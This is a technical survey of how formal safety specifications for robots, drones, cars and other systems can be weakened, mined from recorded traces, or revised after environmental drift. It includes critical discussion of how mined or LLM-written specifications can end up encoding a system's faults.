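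A requirement can weaken less obviously when its trigger depends on a learned component's output. Suppose the requirement reads "whenever the network reports a person within 5 metres, slow down". If drift makes the network miss people, the trigger occurs less often, and a monitor will record fewer violations even as the robot becomes more dangerous. The trigger should therefore refer to the person's actual distance, which someone has to measure independently of the network, at least during tests.

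Vacuity is easy to test for. One test is to count how often the trigger occurred and report that number beside the pass rate. Another is to replace B, the required response, with something impossible and check the formula again. If "whenever a person is near, 0 = 1" also holds on the recorded traces, nobody was ever near. Neither test determines how many encounters are enough, but both distinguish a robot that passed 10,000 encounters from one that had none.

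### Measuring how weak a formula is

Comparing sets of traces only says whether one formula is weaker than another. It doesn't say by how much, and it says nothing about incomparable formulas. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, try to fill this gap for GR(1), a restricted form of LTL from which programs can build controllers fairly quickly. They count the different ways in which a trace may begin under a formula and measure how fast that count grows with length. For a formula that constrains every step, the measure is

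lim (1/n) · log_r N(n)

where N(n) is the number of permitted beginnings of length n, and r is the number of combinations of signals possible at each step. This is a version of the Hausdorff dimension, which mathematicians use to measure the size of fractals.

For example, three on-off signals a, b and c have eight combinations at each step. The rule "a and b are always on" allows two of them, so there are 2ⁿ allowed beginnings of length n and the measure is log₈ 2, or 1/3. The rule "c is always on" allows four combinations, so its measure is 2/3. Neither rule implies the other, but the second is weaker in the sense that it allows more sequences of a given length.

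The measure can give two rules the same score even when one is strictly stronger. "The lift is always stopped" is strictly stronger than "once the lift stops, it stays stopped", yet both score 0, because the number of beginnings that the second rule allows grows too slowly to raise the score. The measure also scores rules about what must happen infinitely often the same as no rule at all, because it counts finite beginnings and these rules allow all of them. Cavezza and colleagues therefore add a second number, which measures how much behaviour such a rule excludes.

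A test of this on a three-floor lift compared assumptions about which buttons people keep pressing. The first number was 0.7925 in each case below, so the ranking depended on the second.

| Assumption about passengers | Behaviour excluded |
|---|---|
| Someone keeps pressing some button | 0.5 |
| Someone keeps pressing button 2 or 3 | 0.5975 |
| Someone keeps pressing button 1 | 0.695 |

The ranking is sensible because each assumption leaves passengers less choice than the one above it. The measure also separated more formulas than implication did. In one specification for devices sharing a connection on a chip, implication ordered 63.9 percent of the 36 pairs of candidate assumptions, while the measure gave different scores to 88.9 percent.

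However, the measure counts every trace equally, regardless of how much it matters. In another version of the lift example, an alarm makes the lift stop. Cavezza and colleagues compared the assumption that nobody ever presses the first-floor button with the assumption that the alarm never sounds. The first scored 0.3694 and the second 0.3746, so the measure ranks assuming away the alarm as the milder restriction. They find this reasonable, because it excludes only traces that end with the lift stuck after an error, whereas the other assumption excludes normal trips to the first floor. For safety, the ranking should be reversed, because if the alarm never sounds, the requirement to stop for it holds vacuously and the specification no longer covers the emergencies the alarm is meant for.

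### Writing flexibility into the requirement

So far, weakening has meant replacing one formula with another. An alternative is to state in advance which requirements may be relaxed and why. Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues (2010) designed the requirements language *RELAX* for this purpose, intending it for systems that must keep running in conditions nobody can fully list beforehand, such as smart homes with unreliable sensors.

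An engineer begins with statements of what the system "shall" do and asks whether each one must always hold. If so, it becomes an invariant, which the system may never relax. For each of the others, the engineer records the relevant part of the environment, what the sensors can observe, how those observations relate to the environment, and which other requirements a relaxation would affect. If this reveals no real uncertainty, the requirement also becomes an invariant. Otherwise the engineer adds a phrase to it such as "as early as possible" or "as many as possible".

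In one example, an office must synchronise the contact lists on Alice's devices when she arrives and every 30 minutes afterwards. Under the relaxed version, synchronisation must start as early as possible after she enters and repeat at intervals as close as possible to 30 minutes. A second requirement is that all devices always hold the same data. Its relaxed version requires that as many devices as possible hold the same data, and that all of them eventually do.

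Whittle and colleagues use fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, to give phrases such as "as early as possible" an exact meaning. The degree is 1 if the event happens immediately, and it falls as the delay grows but never reaches 0. The phrase therefore "technically allows" the event to happen at any later time. For example, a synchronisation that starts next month still satisfies the requirement to a small degree.

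The engineer has to set any lower limit separately. In the case study, based on a planning document from the Fraunhofer research institute, Mary is 65, has high blood pressure, and lives in a home that monitors her diet. The home must keep her liquid intake as close as possible to the ideal during the day and ensure a minimum before bedtime. Her intake may deviate from the ideal when a sensor fails or she waters the flowers from her cup, but the home must still ensure the minimum. The rule about raising an alarm when Mary shows no activity also remained an invariant, while the rule about saving energy was relaxed.

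Listing the sources of uncertainty sometimes removes the need to relax a requirement. The original smart home plan used radio tags to track food in the fridge. When the researchers listed the information the home needed, they realised that tags would miss untagged and half-eaten food, and suggested adding cameras and weight sensors. If better sensors removed the uncertainty completely, the requirement could stay the same. But there is little evidence for RELAX. The researchers applied it themselves to examples of smart homes, and at the time they had no tools for analysing the relaxed requirements.

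### Finding the smallest relaxation

RELAX does not specify how a running system should decide how much to weaken a requirement. Chu and colleagues make that choice by optimization. They consider a drone with two features that require incompatible actions, such as the organ-delivery drone when its battery is running low. The usual solution is to rank the features and follow only the higher-ranked one. They instead weaken one or both requirements until a single course of action satisfies both.

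Their notation, weakSTL, resembles parametric STL, except that each adjustable number has a limit on how far it may move. For instance, an operator may let a minimum altitude of 5 metres fall by up to 3 metres. The weakest permitted version, 2 metres, is the minimal requirement. The degree of weakening is the gain in robustness:

Δ = ρ(weakened requirement) − ρ(original requirement)

Whenever two features conflict, a solver looks for new numbers and a sequence of actions that make the sum of the two Δs as small as possible. The solution has to meet these conditions:

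- The past is what the sensors recorded.
- The future follows from the chosen actions, according to a model of the drone and its surroundings.
- Both weakened requirements hold over the whole trace.
- No number moves beyond its limit.

This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it.

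The drone in the first section flew at 6, 3 and 5.5 metres at times 0, 1 and 2, so its robustness for "always above 5 metres" was −2. Chu and colleagues shorten the interval so that the rule applies only at time 0, which raises the robustness to +1 and gives a degree of weakening of 3. Lowering the required altitude to 2 metres for the whole interval gives the same two values. But the first revision would let the drone hit the ground at time 1, while the second keeps it above 2 metres throughout. The degree of weakening is calculated from this one flight, so it doesn't measure what the new rule would permit on others. A designer has to rule out the dangerous revision by limiting how far the interval may shrink.

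The team tested the method in a drone simulator on two conflicts, with 25 random scenarios for each. In the delivery case, the drone had to begin landing once its battery fell below 40 percent. The solver could lower this threshold to 20 percent but could not change the delivery requirement. In the surveillance case, the drone had to stay more than 10 metres from a pursuing drone and also keep away from the edge of its area. The solver could reduce the minimum distance from the pursuer to 2 metres.

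Averaged over both requirements, robustness was higher with weakening than with a fixed ranking. The comparison partly favours weakening, because a ranking sacrifices one requirement by design and this lowers the average. The preferred feature still did best on its own requirement when the drone simply obeyed it. The researchers had also expected weakening to protect the minimal requirements more reliably, but it did not. Sometimes the drone could no longer avoid the boundary, so no permitted weakening worked and the system fell back on one of the two features. The worst robustness at the boundary was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with a ranking. Chu and colleagues conclude that a ranking may be better for critical functions such as emergency braking.

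### The smallest relaxation may not be unique

*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) applies a similar idea to cars and examines ties. A car in a narrow street may have to yield to an ambulance, stay on its side of a double yellow line and keep clear of parked vehicles. If it can't do all three, an ordinary controller finds no solution and stops the car, which may block the ambulance.

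One controller divides requirements into those it must satisfy and those it may weaken. Each requirement φ that it may weaken gets an allowance δ, and its robustness may fall as low as −δ. The controller then chooses actions that minimize the sum of the allowances. If the sum is zero, the requirements did not conflict.

Several solutions can have the same sum. Suppose the car needs another half metre to let the ambulance through. It could cross the line by half a metre, pass the parked cars half a metre closer than it should, or split the half metre between the two. Each option gives a sum of 0.5. The sum also depends on the units, because there is no natural way to convert between an allowance for speed and one for distance. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres would make every distance allowance 100 times larger but leave an allowance in metres per second unchanged.

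Wu and Lyu therefore add a second stage that compares consequences. For each nearby road user, the controller multiplies the probability of a collision by its severity and by how vulnerable the person is, so a pedestrian counts for more than someone in a car. It then discards any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. The remaining options usually trade one person's risk against another's. Mathematics alone can't determine which to choose, so someone has to decide how much risk to a cyclist is acceptable to get an ambulance through sooner.

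### Weakening with a way back

*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to strengthen a requirement again after it has been weakened. Each requirement is written in parametric STL and has an ideal version, a minimal version and a current version somewhere between them. When something goes wrong, the solver finds the smallest weakening of the current version that the system can meet. When conditions improve, it finds the largest strengthening, up to the ideal.

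In principle, the system should degrade to a weaker requirement when the environment can prevent it from meeting the current one. If it can guarantee the current requirement whatever the environment does, it should try to meet a stronger one. Checking this continually would take too much computing time, so the system waits for particular events, such as a thruster failing or the water clearing.

Suppose an underwater vehicle must keep its thrust above 100 newtons, and it produces 110 newtons and then 80. Its lowest thrust is 20 newtons below the limit, so the robustness is −20. Lowering the limit to 70 newtons would raise the robustness to +10, so the degree of weakening is 30. But a limit just below 80 would be enough for this trace, and the solver should find that smaller change.

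The researchers simulated a vehicle inspecting a pipeline on the seabed in 100 random scenarios. In murky water, the vehicle normally had to get back within 10 metres of the pipe in 5 seconds, but the solver could extend this limit to 15 seconds. It could also lower the required thrust from 100 to 50 newtons. With these weakened requirements available, the vehicle inspected an average of 86.10 metres of pipe, compared with 49.63 metres under an existing system that responds to each problem with a fixed action. Results also varied more with weakening, with a standard deviation of 36.68 metres against 23.30 for the existing system.

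It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from weakening the requirements. The new system also plans its actions with a model of the vehicle, whereas the older one dives a set distance when it loses sight of the pipe. Chu, Koe and colleagues credit both the planning and the flexible requirements for the gain, but their experiment does not separate the two. A fairer test would run the same planner with fixed requirements.

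The computation averaged 0.35 seconds, within the vehicle's half-second control cycle, and fewer than 2 percent of cycles ended without a solution. Chu, Koe and colleagues warn against using the method for safety-critical requirements such as collision avoidance, which they regard as non-negotiable.

### Graceful degradation or a lower bar

When the underwater vehicle switches to a lower thrust requirement after a failure, engineers call it graceful degradation. If a manager made the same change because the vehicle kept failing its tests, the engineers would probably call it lowering the bar. The two revised formulas could be identical, so the difference must be in how the change came about and how long it lasts.

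A legitimate weakening should have a stated cause that someone can check. RELAX requires this by making specification writers state which part of the environment is uncertain and which sensors observe it. The cause could be that the left thruster has failed, but it can't just be that the vehicle doesn't meet the requirement, because that would justify any weakening.

The change should also be no larger than its cause requires, measured from the original requirement. Chu, Koe and colleagues' solver measures each weakening from the current version, so small steps could add up to a large change. Their minimal requirement prevents this by limiting the total weakening, however many steps are taken.

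Finally, the weakening should be temporary. In the underwater vehicle, it ends when a sensor detects that conditions have improved. This works when the water is temporarily murky, but drift is by definition a lasting change. If the sea has become permanently murkier, the sensor never detects an improvement, and the weakened requirement becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

The ventilator that must run for 120 minutes after a power failure is a hard case. Andrew and colleagues note that this is a regulatory requirement, and imagine a degraded ventilator that can guarantee only 90 minutes. Suppose the reason is an ageing battery. The cause is real and easy to check, and 90 minutes is the strongest requirement the ventilator can meet. But the battery will keep ageing, and next year the strongest requirement it can meet may be 80 minutes, for an equally good reason.

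The battery's condition doesn't affect how long patients need a ventilator to last in a power cut, so a worn battery is a poor reason to lower the requirement from 120 minutes to 90. A ventilator that runs for 90 minutes is still much better than none, and withdrawing it could harm the patients the rule is meant to protect. That is a good reason to keep the machine in use for now, perhaps only in wards with a backup generator. If hospitals could now restore power within an hour, 90 minutes might be enough, but that would be equally true if the battery were new.

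The exception should therefore have an expiry date that doesn't depend on recovery. The hospital might accept 90 minutes for three months while it orders a new battery. After that, the 120-minute rule applies again, and the hospital must replace the battery, retire the ventilator or persuade the regulator that 120 minutes is no longer necessary.

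## Mining specifications from recorded behaviour

The methods for weakening a requirement all start from a written one, but many systems have no precise requirement. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) lists examples as vague as "better fuel-efficiency" and "resistance to turbulence". However, engineers usually have recordings of the system at work. Specification mining means inferring a specification from such recordings.

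Mining is especially appealing after drift because new recordings keep arriving anyway. A team can run the algorithm again on last month's traces and get a formula that fits the new conditions without writing it by hand. Whether the team should adopt that formula as a requirement depends on what the algorithm computes.

### The smallest formula that separates good traces from bad

The standard version of the problem starts with traces sorted into good and bad. The task is to find the smallest LTL formula that every good trace satisfies and no bad trace satisfies. A formula's size is its number of distinct subformulas. For example, p → F b has size 4, because its subformulas are p, b, F b and the whole formula.

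Without the size condition, the problem is trivial. Neider and Roy (2025) explain in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that one can compare each good trace with each bad one, note the first step at which they differ, and join these differences into one long formula. The formula fits the sample perfectly, but it only lists differences between particular recordings, so it probably won't fit the next recording.

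Suppose a car produces three short traces, where p means that a pedestrian is near and b means that the brakes are on.

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | b | – | Good |
| B | – | – | – | Good |
| C | p | – | – | Bad |

Neider and Roy describe an exact method, which Neider and Gavran published in 2018. It turns the search into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of yes-or-no values meets a list of constraints:

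1. Choose a size n, starting with 1, and set out n empty boxes for the parts of the unknown formula.
2. For each box, introduce yes-or-no variables for the symbol it holds and for the boxes that symbol applies to. Add constraints so that each box holds exactly one symbol and the boxes together form a proper formula.
3. For each box, trace and step, introduce a variable for whether that part of the formula is true there. Add constraints for the meaning of each symbol. For instance, a "not" box is true exactly where the box below it is false.
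4. Require the top box to be true at the start of every good trace and false at the start of every bad one.
5. Run a solver on all the constraints. If it finds suitable values, read the formula off them. If it proves that there are none, increase n by one and start again.

The method rules out every smaller size first, so the formula it returns is as small as possible. In the example, the formula must contain both p and b, because A and C differ only in b, while B and C differ only in p. No formula of size 3 or less works. At size 4, the solver can return p → F b, which means that if a pedestrian is near at the start, the brakes come on at some point.

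The solver could equally return p → X b, where X means "at the next step". The three traces give no reason to prefer one formula to the other. Both lack an "always", so they apply only to pedestrians who are near at step 1. A trace in which a pedestrian first comes near at step 2 and the car never brakes would satisfy both formulas. Adding that trace to the sample as a bad trace would rule them out, and the solver would have to search for a larger formula, such as G(p → F b).

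Learning LTLf formulas is NP-complete, so exact searches become very slow as formulas grow. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents BOLT, which saves time by listing formulas up to about size 8 and then combining them using only "and" and "or". BOLT was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on 70 percent of the benchmarks, and its formulas were as small or smaller in 98 percent of cases.

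Real samples also have wrong labels, and sometimes they have no bad traces at all. To handle wrong labels, Neider and Roy describe versions of the method that let the formula misclassify a few traces. If there are no bad traces, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which is useless. One way to get a tight description of what the system did is to set a maximum size and look for a formula within it that fits all the traces and is not weaker than any other such formula.

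### Filling in the numbers of a template

Engineers often know the form of a requirement but not its numbers. They can then write it in parametric STL and mine only the parameters. Jin and colleagues did this for simulated control systems in 2013, and *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) extends that work.

Their running example is a model of a car with a four-speed automatic transmission. The designers want the engine to stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the car below 120 miles per hour, but simulations break both limits. This result alone doesn't tell the designers how far the car exceeds the limits, so Jin and colleagues replace the two numbers with parameters and look for limits that do hold. Their method repeats three steps:

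1. From the traces so far, find the parameter values that make the formula as strong as possible while every trace still satisfies it.
2. Run a falsifier, a program that searches for throttle and brake inputs that make the model violate this formula. It does so by looking for inputs that push the formula's robustness below zero.
3. If the falsifier finds a counterexample, add that trace to the others and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

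In step 1, the program looks for the strongest formula because a weak one may be true but useless, such as "the car cannot go faster than the speed of light". The search is quick when raising a parameter always makes the formula easier to satisfy, or always makes it harder. For example, raising a speed limit can only make the formula easier to satisfy, so the program can find the lowest limit that still holds by repeatedly halving the range.

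The formula may still be false when the loop stops. No algorithm can always determine whether a model this complex has a violating trace, so stopping means only that an extensive search found none. Jin and colleagues argue that such a formula is probably close to the truth and so still useful. Engineers can use it to understand old, undocumented code or to check that a later version of a controller behaves like the earlier one.

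Mining can also expose faults. Jin and colleagues look for unwanted oscillation by mining the time a signal takes to settle, which drives the falsifier towards runs where the signal settles late or never. They found a bug this way in an industrial model of a diesel engine's air supply, and a designer confirmed it.

When a counterexample appears, this loop revises the formula instead of reporting a fault in the system, as ordinary testing would. Each new trace either leaves the formula unchanged or loosens it, so a person had to look at the behaviour and recognise it as wrong to find the engine bug.

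### A deadline that follows the system

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 m/s and has to stop when a person steps into its path. The engineers write the template

G ( person in path → F[0,b] stopped )

and leave the deadline b open. In the first month, the robot takes 1.2, 1.9 and 2.4 seconds to stop. The strongest deadline that fits is 2.4 seconds. Then the robot moves to a district with poor street lighting, where it takes 2.1, 3.3 and 3.9 seconds. The same calculation now gives 3.9 seconds.

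| Period | Delays (s) | Mined deadline (s) | Distance covered by the deadline (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 1.2, 1.9, 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.60 |
| After drift | 2.1, 3.3, 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.85 |

The last column assumes that the robot keeps its full speed until it stops. If a person steps out 5 metres ahead, the robot has to stop within about 3.3 seconds. A monitor using the old deadline would have reported two of the three new delays as violations, but with the new deadline it reports none, even though a robot that takes 3.9 seconds hits the person.

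The calculation used only the delays, not the distance of 5 metres or the robot's speed, so it could not establish whether 3.9 seconds is safe. The first deadline was safe only because the robot happened to be quick enough. If the robot had taken 3.9 seconds from the start, mining would have produced that deadline in the first month.

If a team reran the calculation every night as the robot slowed down, the deadline would rise in small steps from 2.4 to 3.9 seconds. Research on updating STL formulas as data arrives seems less developed than research on mining them once. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) addresses formulas learned from data whose inputs later change, and treats each formula as a classifier that accepts a trace when the trace's robustness is positive. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal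 Logic Learning* (2026) adds a filter to any STL learner. The filter uses calibrated thresholds to accept or reject each new formula, producing a set of formulas with a statistical guarantee of reliability. Such methods could make a mined deadline a more reliable summary of the data, but the deadline mined from the robot's new delays would still be about 3.9 seconds.

### What recent miners recover

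A mined formula may also be impossible for any controller to satisfy. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GR1MINE, a miner for GR(1), the restricted form of LTL. GR1MINE fixes the formula's overall structure as assumptions → guarantees, and the solver fills in the parts. The user states which signals the environment controls and which the system controls.

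The researchers took 60 existing GR(1) specifications and generated 20 good and 20 bad traces from each. With a three-minute limit per specification, GR1MINE found a formula separating the good traces from the bad for all 60, while a general LTL miner called ATLAS found one for 33. On another 60 specifications that were not in GR(1) form, GR1MINE succeeded for 38 and ATLAS for 18. All 98 of GR1MINE's formulas were realizable, but 12 of ATLAS's 51 were not.

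In one failure, involving a buffer that receives requests from several senders, ATLAS returned a formula meaning "sender 16 eventually makes a request". This separates the good traces from the bad ones, but the controller can't guarantee it because it doesn't control sender 16. A general miner has no information about who controls which signal, and all the unrealizable formulas had this fault. GR1MINE can use the request only in an assumption. Still, a realizable formula isn't necessarily the right one. A formula counted as a success in the experiment if it separated 40 traces of six steps each, which is easier than recovering the original specification.

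Timing causes a different problem for LTL miners, because LTL ignores clock time. In *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026) describe a scheduler with a good trace and a bad trace that contain the same events in the same order. The only difference is that a task finishes after 3.5 time units in the good trace and 12.5 in the bad one. Their method finds a whole number between the two delays and uses it to define a new proposition, such as "the task finishes within 12 units". It adds such propositions to the traces and then runs an ordinary LTL miner.

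Any whole-number deadline from 4 to 12 would separate these two traces equally well. The algorithm picks 12, but a deadline of 4 would be three times as strict. Choosing between them requires knowing why the task has a deadline.

Sensors can also give wrong readings. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for a limited number of them in each trace. For each recorded trace, its method considers every trace that differs by at most that number of readings, then looks for a formula that fits at least one trace in each group. In tests on six common patterns, it recovered part of the true formula in five.

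In another test, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four versions, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This leaves out the temperature condition and reverses the rule, so an air conditioner that never switched on would satisfy the mined formula.

*Mining Beyond the Bools*, by Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), includes a test that resembles drift. In a simple computer game, a player has to walk around a cliff to reach a goal. The researchers mined a specification from games on a single board, where the cliff was one row high, and built a controller from it. The mined rule kept the player out of the bottom row except at the start and the goal, which was correct for that board. On 50 boards of other sizes, with cliffs up to three rows high, the controller won only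 17 games. When they mined from varied boards, the controller won all 50. Varied data helped because it included cliffs of different heights, but nobody can record a change in the environment before it happens.

### The objection that mining turns faults into rules

The robot's deadline illustrates a general objection to using mined specifications as safety requirements. It has four premises:

1. Mining returns a formula that fits what the system did.
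2. What the system did includes any faults it had.
3. A safety requirement states what the system must do, even if it doesn't do it.
4. The fact that a system behaves in a certain way does not establish that the behaviour is acceptable.

A requirement mined from a faulty system may therefore permit the faults. The system will then pass, and a monitor based on the requirement will no longer report the behaviour that most needs attention.

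Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, who invented the technique, raised this objection early in their talk *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, asking whether engineers aren't supposed to check the design against the requirements. They answered partly that design rarely proceeds in such a neat order, and that engineers often still have to work out what performance to require. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* describes mined formulas as "de facto" specifications for an engineer to refine into requirements.

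This defence partly answers the fourth premise. If a controller has worked for ten years and its users are satisfied, its behaviour is decent evidence of what they want. But the evidence is much weaker after drift, because people were satisfied with a robot that stopped within 2.4 seconds, and nobody has yet approved one that takes 3.9.

The second premise matters most if the fault is common. If a miner treats every trace as good and looks for the strongest formula that fits them all, that formula has to allow for even a single slow response. The first premise is the easiest to challenge, because it holds fully only when nobody has labelled any traces as bad. Most replies therefore try to add information from outside the recordings.

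### Language models that fit specifications to faulty code

A team may be able to avoid the problem by giving a language model the system and the requirement in ordinary language, and having it write the formula. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when the system may be faulty. They used programs instead of traces, but a team faces a similar task after drift if it has a requirement in words and a system that may no longer meet it.

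The study used 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming contest problems. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. For each incorrect program, three language models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) received the problem description and the code and had to write a formal specification. The models were not told that the code was wrong. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

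A successful proof here counts against the specification, because a faithful one should expose the error. A proof may also fail because the specification is wrong or too complicated for the verifier, so the researchers also ran each specification on up to 40 test cases to see which behaviour it accepted. The three models made 2,709 attempts in total.

| Result on an incorrect program | Attempts | Share |
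|---|---|---|
| Faithful specification, and the proof fails | 676 | 25% |
| Wrong specification, and the proof fails | 368 | 14% |
| Specification fits the faulty code, and the program passes | 111 | 4% |
| Specification is too weak, and the program passes | 74 | 3% |
| Unclear | 501 | 18% |
| Invalid syntax | 979 | 36% |

In all, 185 attempts let an incorrect program pass. In 111 of them, the model had written the program's mistake into the specification, as the objection predicts. GPT-5.5 did this in 27 of its 33 such attempts. The counts are approximate because the automatic classification agreed only moderately with human analysis.

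The false pass rate was as low as 7 percent partly because the verifier rarely proved anything about complicated programs. With the same inputs, it proved only 6 of 516 specifications for correct programs with nested loops. Programs without loops give a better comparison. Among these, 57 percent of attempts on correct programs ended in a successful proof, as did 22 percent of attempts on incorrect ones.

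The study also suggests that the code has such a strong influence because specifications that repeat it are easier to prove. On correct programs, the verifier proved 23 percent of the specifications when the models were given only the code, but 18 percent when they were given the requirement as well. In one problem, the requirement defined a shape step by step, while the program calculated its number of cells with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. The verifier immediately proved a specification that copied this formula, but failed on one that followed the requirement, which was harder to prove. A team that keeps whatever specifications the verifier accepts will therefore tend to select the ones that repeat the code.

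Wang and colleagues tried a more elaborate procedure, in which the model first worked out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone, then revised its specification using the verifier's results and a second model's verdict. This raised the share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs from 25 to 29 percent. However, the revision rounds didn't help GPT-5.5, whose total fell from 256 to 251. All the models ran with thinking mode off, so these figures may understate what they can do.

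### Expert labels, bad examples and mined assumptions

The most direct reply to the objection is to have experts label the traces. If an expert marks the robot's 3.3-second stop as good and its 3.9-second stop as bad, the strongest deadline that fits is 3.3 seconds. The first premise then no longer applies, because the formula must fit the expert's judgement as well as the robot's behaviour.

A mined specification can only be as good as the labels on the traces. GR1MINE's tests don't show how well mining works with labels from human experts, because the researchers generated the labelled traces from the original specifications. After drift, a team has no correct specification to generate labels from. An algorithm can select traces for a human teacher to label, but the mined specification then depends heavily on how well that person judges them.

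Methods that tolerate wrong labels can also miss rare failures. Suppose the robot hits someone in one of 200 traces, and an expert correctly labels that trace as bad. A miner that may misclassify 1 percent of the traces can return a formula that accepts this one if that makes the formula shorter, because the miner cannot distinguish a rare accident from a labelling mistake. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the formula to reject certain traces, whatever the overall error rate.

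Another reply is to collect more bad examples. Neider and Roy note that this may be impractical or dangerous with autonomous vehicles and medical devices. It is much easier in simulation. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili and colleagues describe a game in which a player must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. From two good traces and two bad ones, their miner inferred the rule "never move up". A controller that followed this rule led the player into a hole. When that trace was added to the sample, the miner inferred a rule that avoided two of the three holes, but the player fell into the third. After this second fall, the miner found the correct rule.

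For the robot, engineers could simulate people stepping out 5 metres ahead and label each run as bad if the robot touches anyone. Mining would then return a deadline of about 3.3 seconds, however slow the real robot had become. This is the best of the replies because the labels come from the system-level requirement that the robot must not hit people, and mining only derives the deadline from it. But someone has to supply that requirement, and the simulation has to match the new conditions. If people in the new district step out 4 metres ahead, a 3.3-second deadline is too long.

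Bad examples are also useful for checking an existing specification. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested whether specifications written by six language models accepted correct results and rejected incorrect ones on 164 programming problems. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 percent of the problems, and the worst on about 1 percent. The researchers produced the incorrect results by making small changes to programs they knew were correct, but a team with a drifting system often has no such program.

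The third reply is to mine only the assumptions, not the guarantees. An assumption is meant to describe the environment, so the gap between what happens and what ought to happen doesn't arise. For the robot, engineers could mine how far ahead of it people step out, then calculate the deadline from that distance.

A mined assumption can still be too strong, because it covers only what the recordings contain. If nobody in the sample stepped out closer than 5 metres, the tightest assumption that fits is that nobody ever does. If someone later steps out at 4 metres, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers should therefore give assumptions a margin beyond the recorded extremes.

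An assumption about the network's detection distance is also a requirement on the network. If engineers mine that assumption from the behaviour of a network that has become worse, they lower the requirement. They can avoid this by mining only facts about the world outside the system, such as the weather, the road and the people on it.

Even those facts can depend on the system. Suppose people in the new district learn that the robot stops late and start jumping out of its way. The recordings will then support the assumption that people always leave the path within 3 seconds. Under this assumption, a robot that takes 3.9 seconds to stop appears safe, although it is safe only because people are afraid of it. To find out how people would otherwise behave, engineers would need recordings from a robot that stops in time.

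## Revising a specification from counterexamples

A team that already has a formal specification doesn't need to mine a new one whenever conditions change. If a trace breaks one of the assumptions, a program can look for a small change that accounts for the trace and leaves a specification that some controller can still meet. The program works in a loop:

1. A monitor records a trace that violates an assumption.
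2. A learning program, the learner, weakens the assumption until the trace satisfies it.
3. A second program, the synthesizer, checks whether the specification is still realizable. If it is, the synthesizer builds a new controller and the loop ends.
4. If it isn't, the synthesizer produces a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to defeat every controller. The learner uses this to find a guarantee that the environment can break, weakens it, and returns to step 3.

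The program that Andrew and colleagues use to extend deadlines also works from counterexamples, but it keeps the system fixed and weakens the requirement to one that system can meet. *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (2025) describes a similar technique for a logic without time, in which the rule "landing is possible in high or low wind" might become "landing is possible in low wind". The loop above replaces the controller instead. It weakens a guarantee only after the synthesizer has established that no controller can satisfy all the guarantees, which is a better reason for weakening than the failure of one system.

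### GR(1)

Most of these programs use GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, because building controllers from full LTL takes too long. Synthesis in GR(1) is a game between two players. At each step the environment sets the variables it controls, such as whether the water in a mine is high, and the controller then sets its own, such as whether a pump is on. Each assumption or guarantee takes one of three forms:

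- An initial condition describes the first step, for example "the pump starts off".
- An invariant holds at every step and can refer only to neighbouring steps, for example "if the water is high, the pump is on at the next step".
- A fairness condition holds infinitely often, for example "the air keeps returning to being free of methane". In symbols it begins with GF.

The whole specification has this shape, where θ stands for initial conditions, ρ for invariants, and J and K for fairness conditions:

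(θₑ ∧ Gρₑ ∧ GF J₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ Gρₛ ∧ GF K₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Kₙ)

The subscript e marks assumptions, and the subscript s marks guarantees. A rule such as "every request eventually gets a grant" doesn't fit any of the three forms directly, but engineers can express it by adding a variable that records whether a request is waiting.

Synthesis time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula for full LTL. It is polynomial in the number of game states for GR(1), although each extra Boolean variable doubles that number. The synthesizer also computes the winning region, the set of all states from which the controller can still satisfy its guarantees if the environment satisfies the assumptions.

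*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses a stricter definition of realizability than the plain implication. The controller must obey its invariants at each step if the environment has obeyed its own invariants so far. A controller therefore can't break an invariant now, relying on the environment to break one later. But neither definition requires anything more of the controller once the environment has broken an invariant.

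### From adding assumptions to weakening them

Researchers first used counterstrategies on specifications that were unrealizable from the start. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) adds assumptions until some controller can win. In one example, a controller must keep granting access to valid data, although a device can clear the data at any time. The synthesizer first finds that the device can win by requesting and clearing at every step. Assuming that the device sometimes stops requesting rules this out, but the device can still win by always clearing, so the algorithm needs another assumption.

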